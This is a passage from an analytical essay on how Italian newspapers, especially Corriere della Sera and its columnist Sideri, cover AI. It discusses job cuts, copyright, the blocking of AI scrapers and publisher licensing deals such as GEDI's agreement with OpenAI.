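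The study found that nearly a tenth of the *Corriere* items concerned festivals, conferences and other events, many of which had the newspaper's journalists on stage or the newspaper as a partner. Sideri himself was directing an innovation festival in 2019. Such events need speakers, and company executives readily accept invitations. This may explain some of the coverage's optimism better than any editorial line does, though the study doesn't test the idea.

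### Newspapers

Sideri has the most at stake in journalism, his own occupation. The Ordine dei Giornalisti (2025), the professional body for Italian journalists, describes falling sales, readership and trust as global trends that seem irreversible, and blames the web, social media and now AI. Newspapers were losing readers long before ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much AI has added to the decline.

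Como (2025), in *AI in the publishing sector in Italy*, is more alarmed. She says the industry's use of AI is still at a fairly early stage but warns that it could bring large waves of staff cuts, even in the short term. She already sees possible effects in a faster pace of work, the devaluing of some professions and the loss of rights, starting with copyright. Como is a trade unionist as well as a researcher, and the cuts are a prediction. Newspapers usually talk about new skills and tend to overlook her point about pace. A journalist who keeps her job and completes every training course can still end up writing twice as many articles for the same pay.

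A common reply is that AI will take only the routine work. In an article in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, predicted that AI would do reporters' basic work but would not be good at cultivating sources or winning the trust of a frightened witness. He is plausibly right about what is hard to automate, but young reporters learn to deal with sources by doing the basic work. A newspaper that hands all of it to software may have no reporters with those skills in ten years.

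Before ChatGPT, Sideri wanted journalists to popularise innovation, a role that is also vulnerable to AI. A chatbot can now explain a microchip at whatever level the reader likes and answer follow-up questions, but it does not go out and investigate how the chip factory affects the town around it. If Sideri's view of journalism is to survive, it probably has to rely more on reporting and less on explanation.

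Newspapers have a financial stake in copyright. *La chat cattiva che scaccia quella buona* ("The bad chat that drives out the good"), an opinion piece published in Corriere della Sera on 5 February 2024, reported that 90% of leading newspapers in Italy, elsewhere in Europe and in America had begun to block the programs that AI companies use to collect text from websites. Its authorship is unclear. The title plays on the rule that bad money drives out good, and the piece stressed that the quality of a chatbot's answers depends on its training data.

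The title suggests the difficulty with blocking. Each newspaper has good reason to stop a company from taking its articles for nothing, but if most serious newspapers do so, future models will learn more from sources that don't. Blocking also does nothing about articles that a company has already collected. Payment would ease the problem, and some publishers have made agreements. In September 2024 GEDI, then the publisher of *La Repubblica*, announced one with OpenAI that allowed ChatGPT to show its newspapers' content with links to the originals. Two months later the Garante warned GEDI that its archives contained personal data that it might have no right to share.

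At the *Corriere*, the equivalent decision belongs to its publisher, RCS, which Urbano Cairo chairs. It is unclear whether RCS has an agreement with OpenAI, or whether Sideri has written about one. Readers of a column about ChatGPT should know if the newspaper earns money from the company that makes it, though an agreement would not show that Sideri had softened his views.
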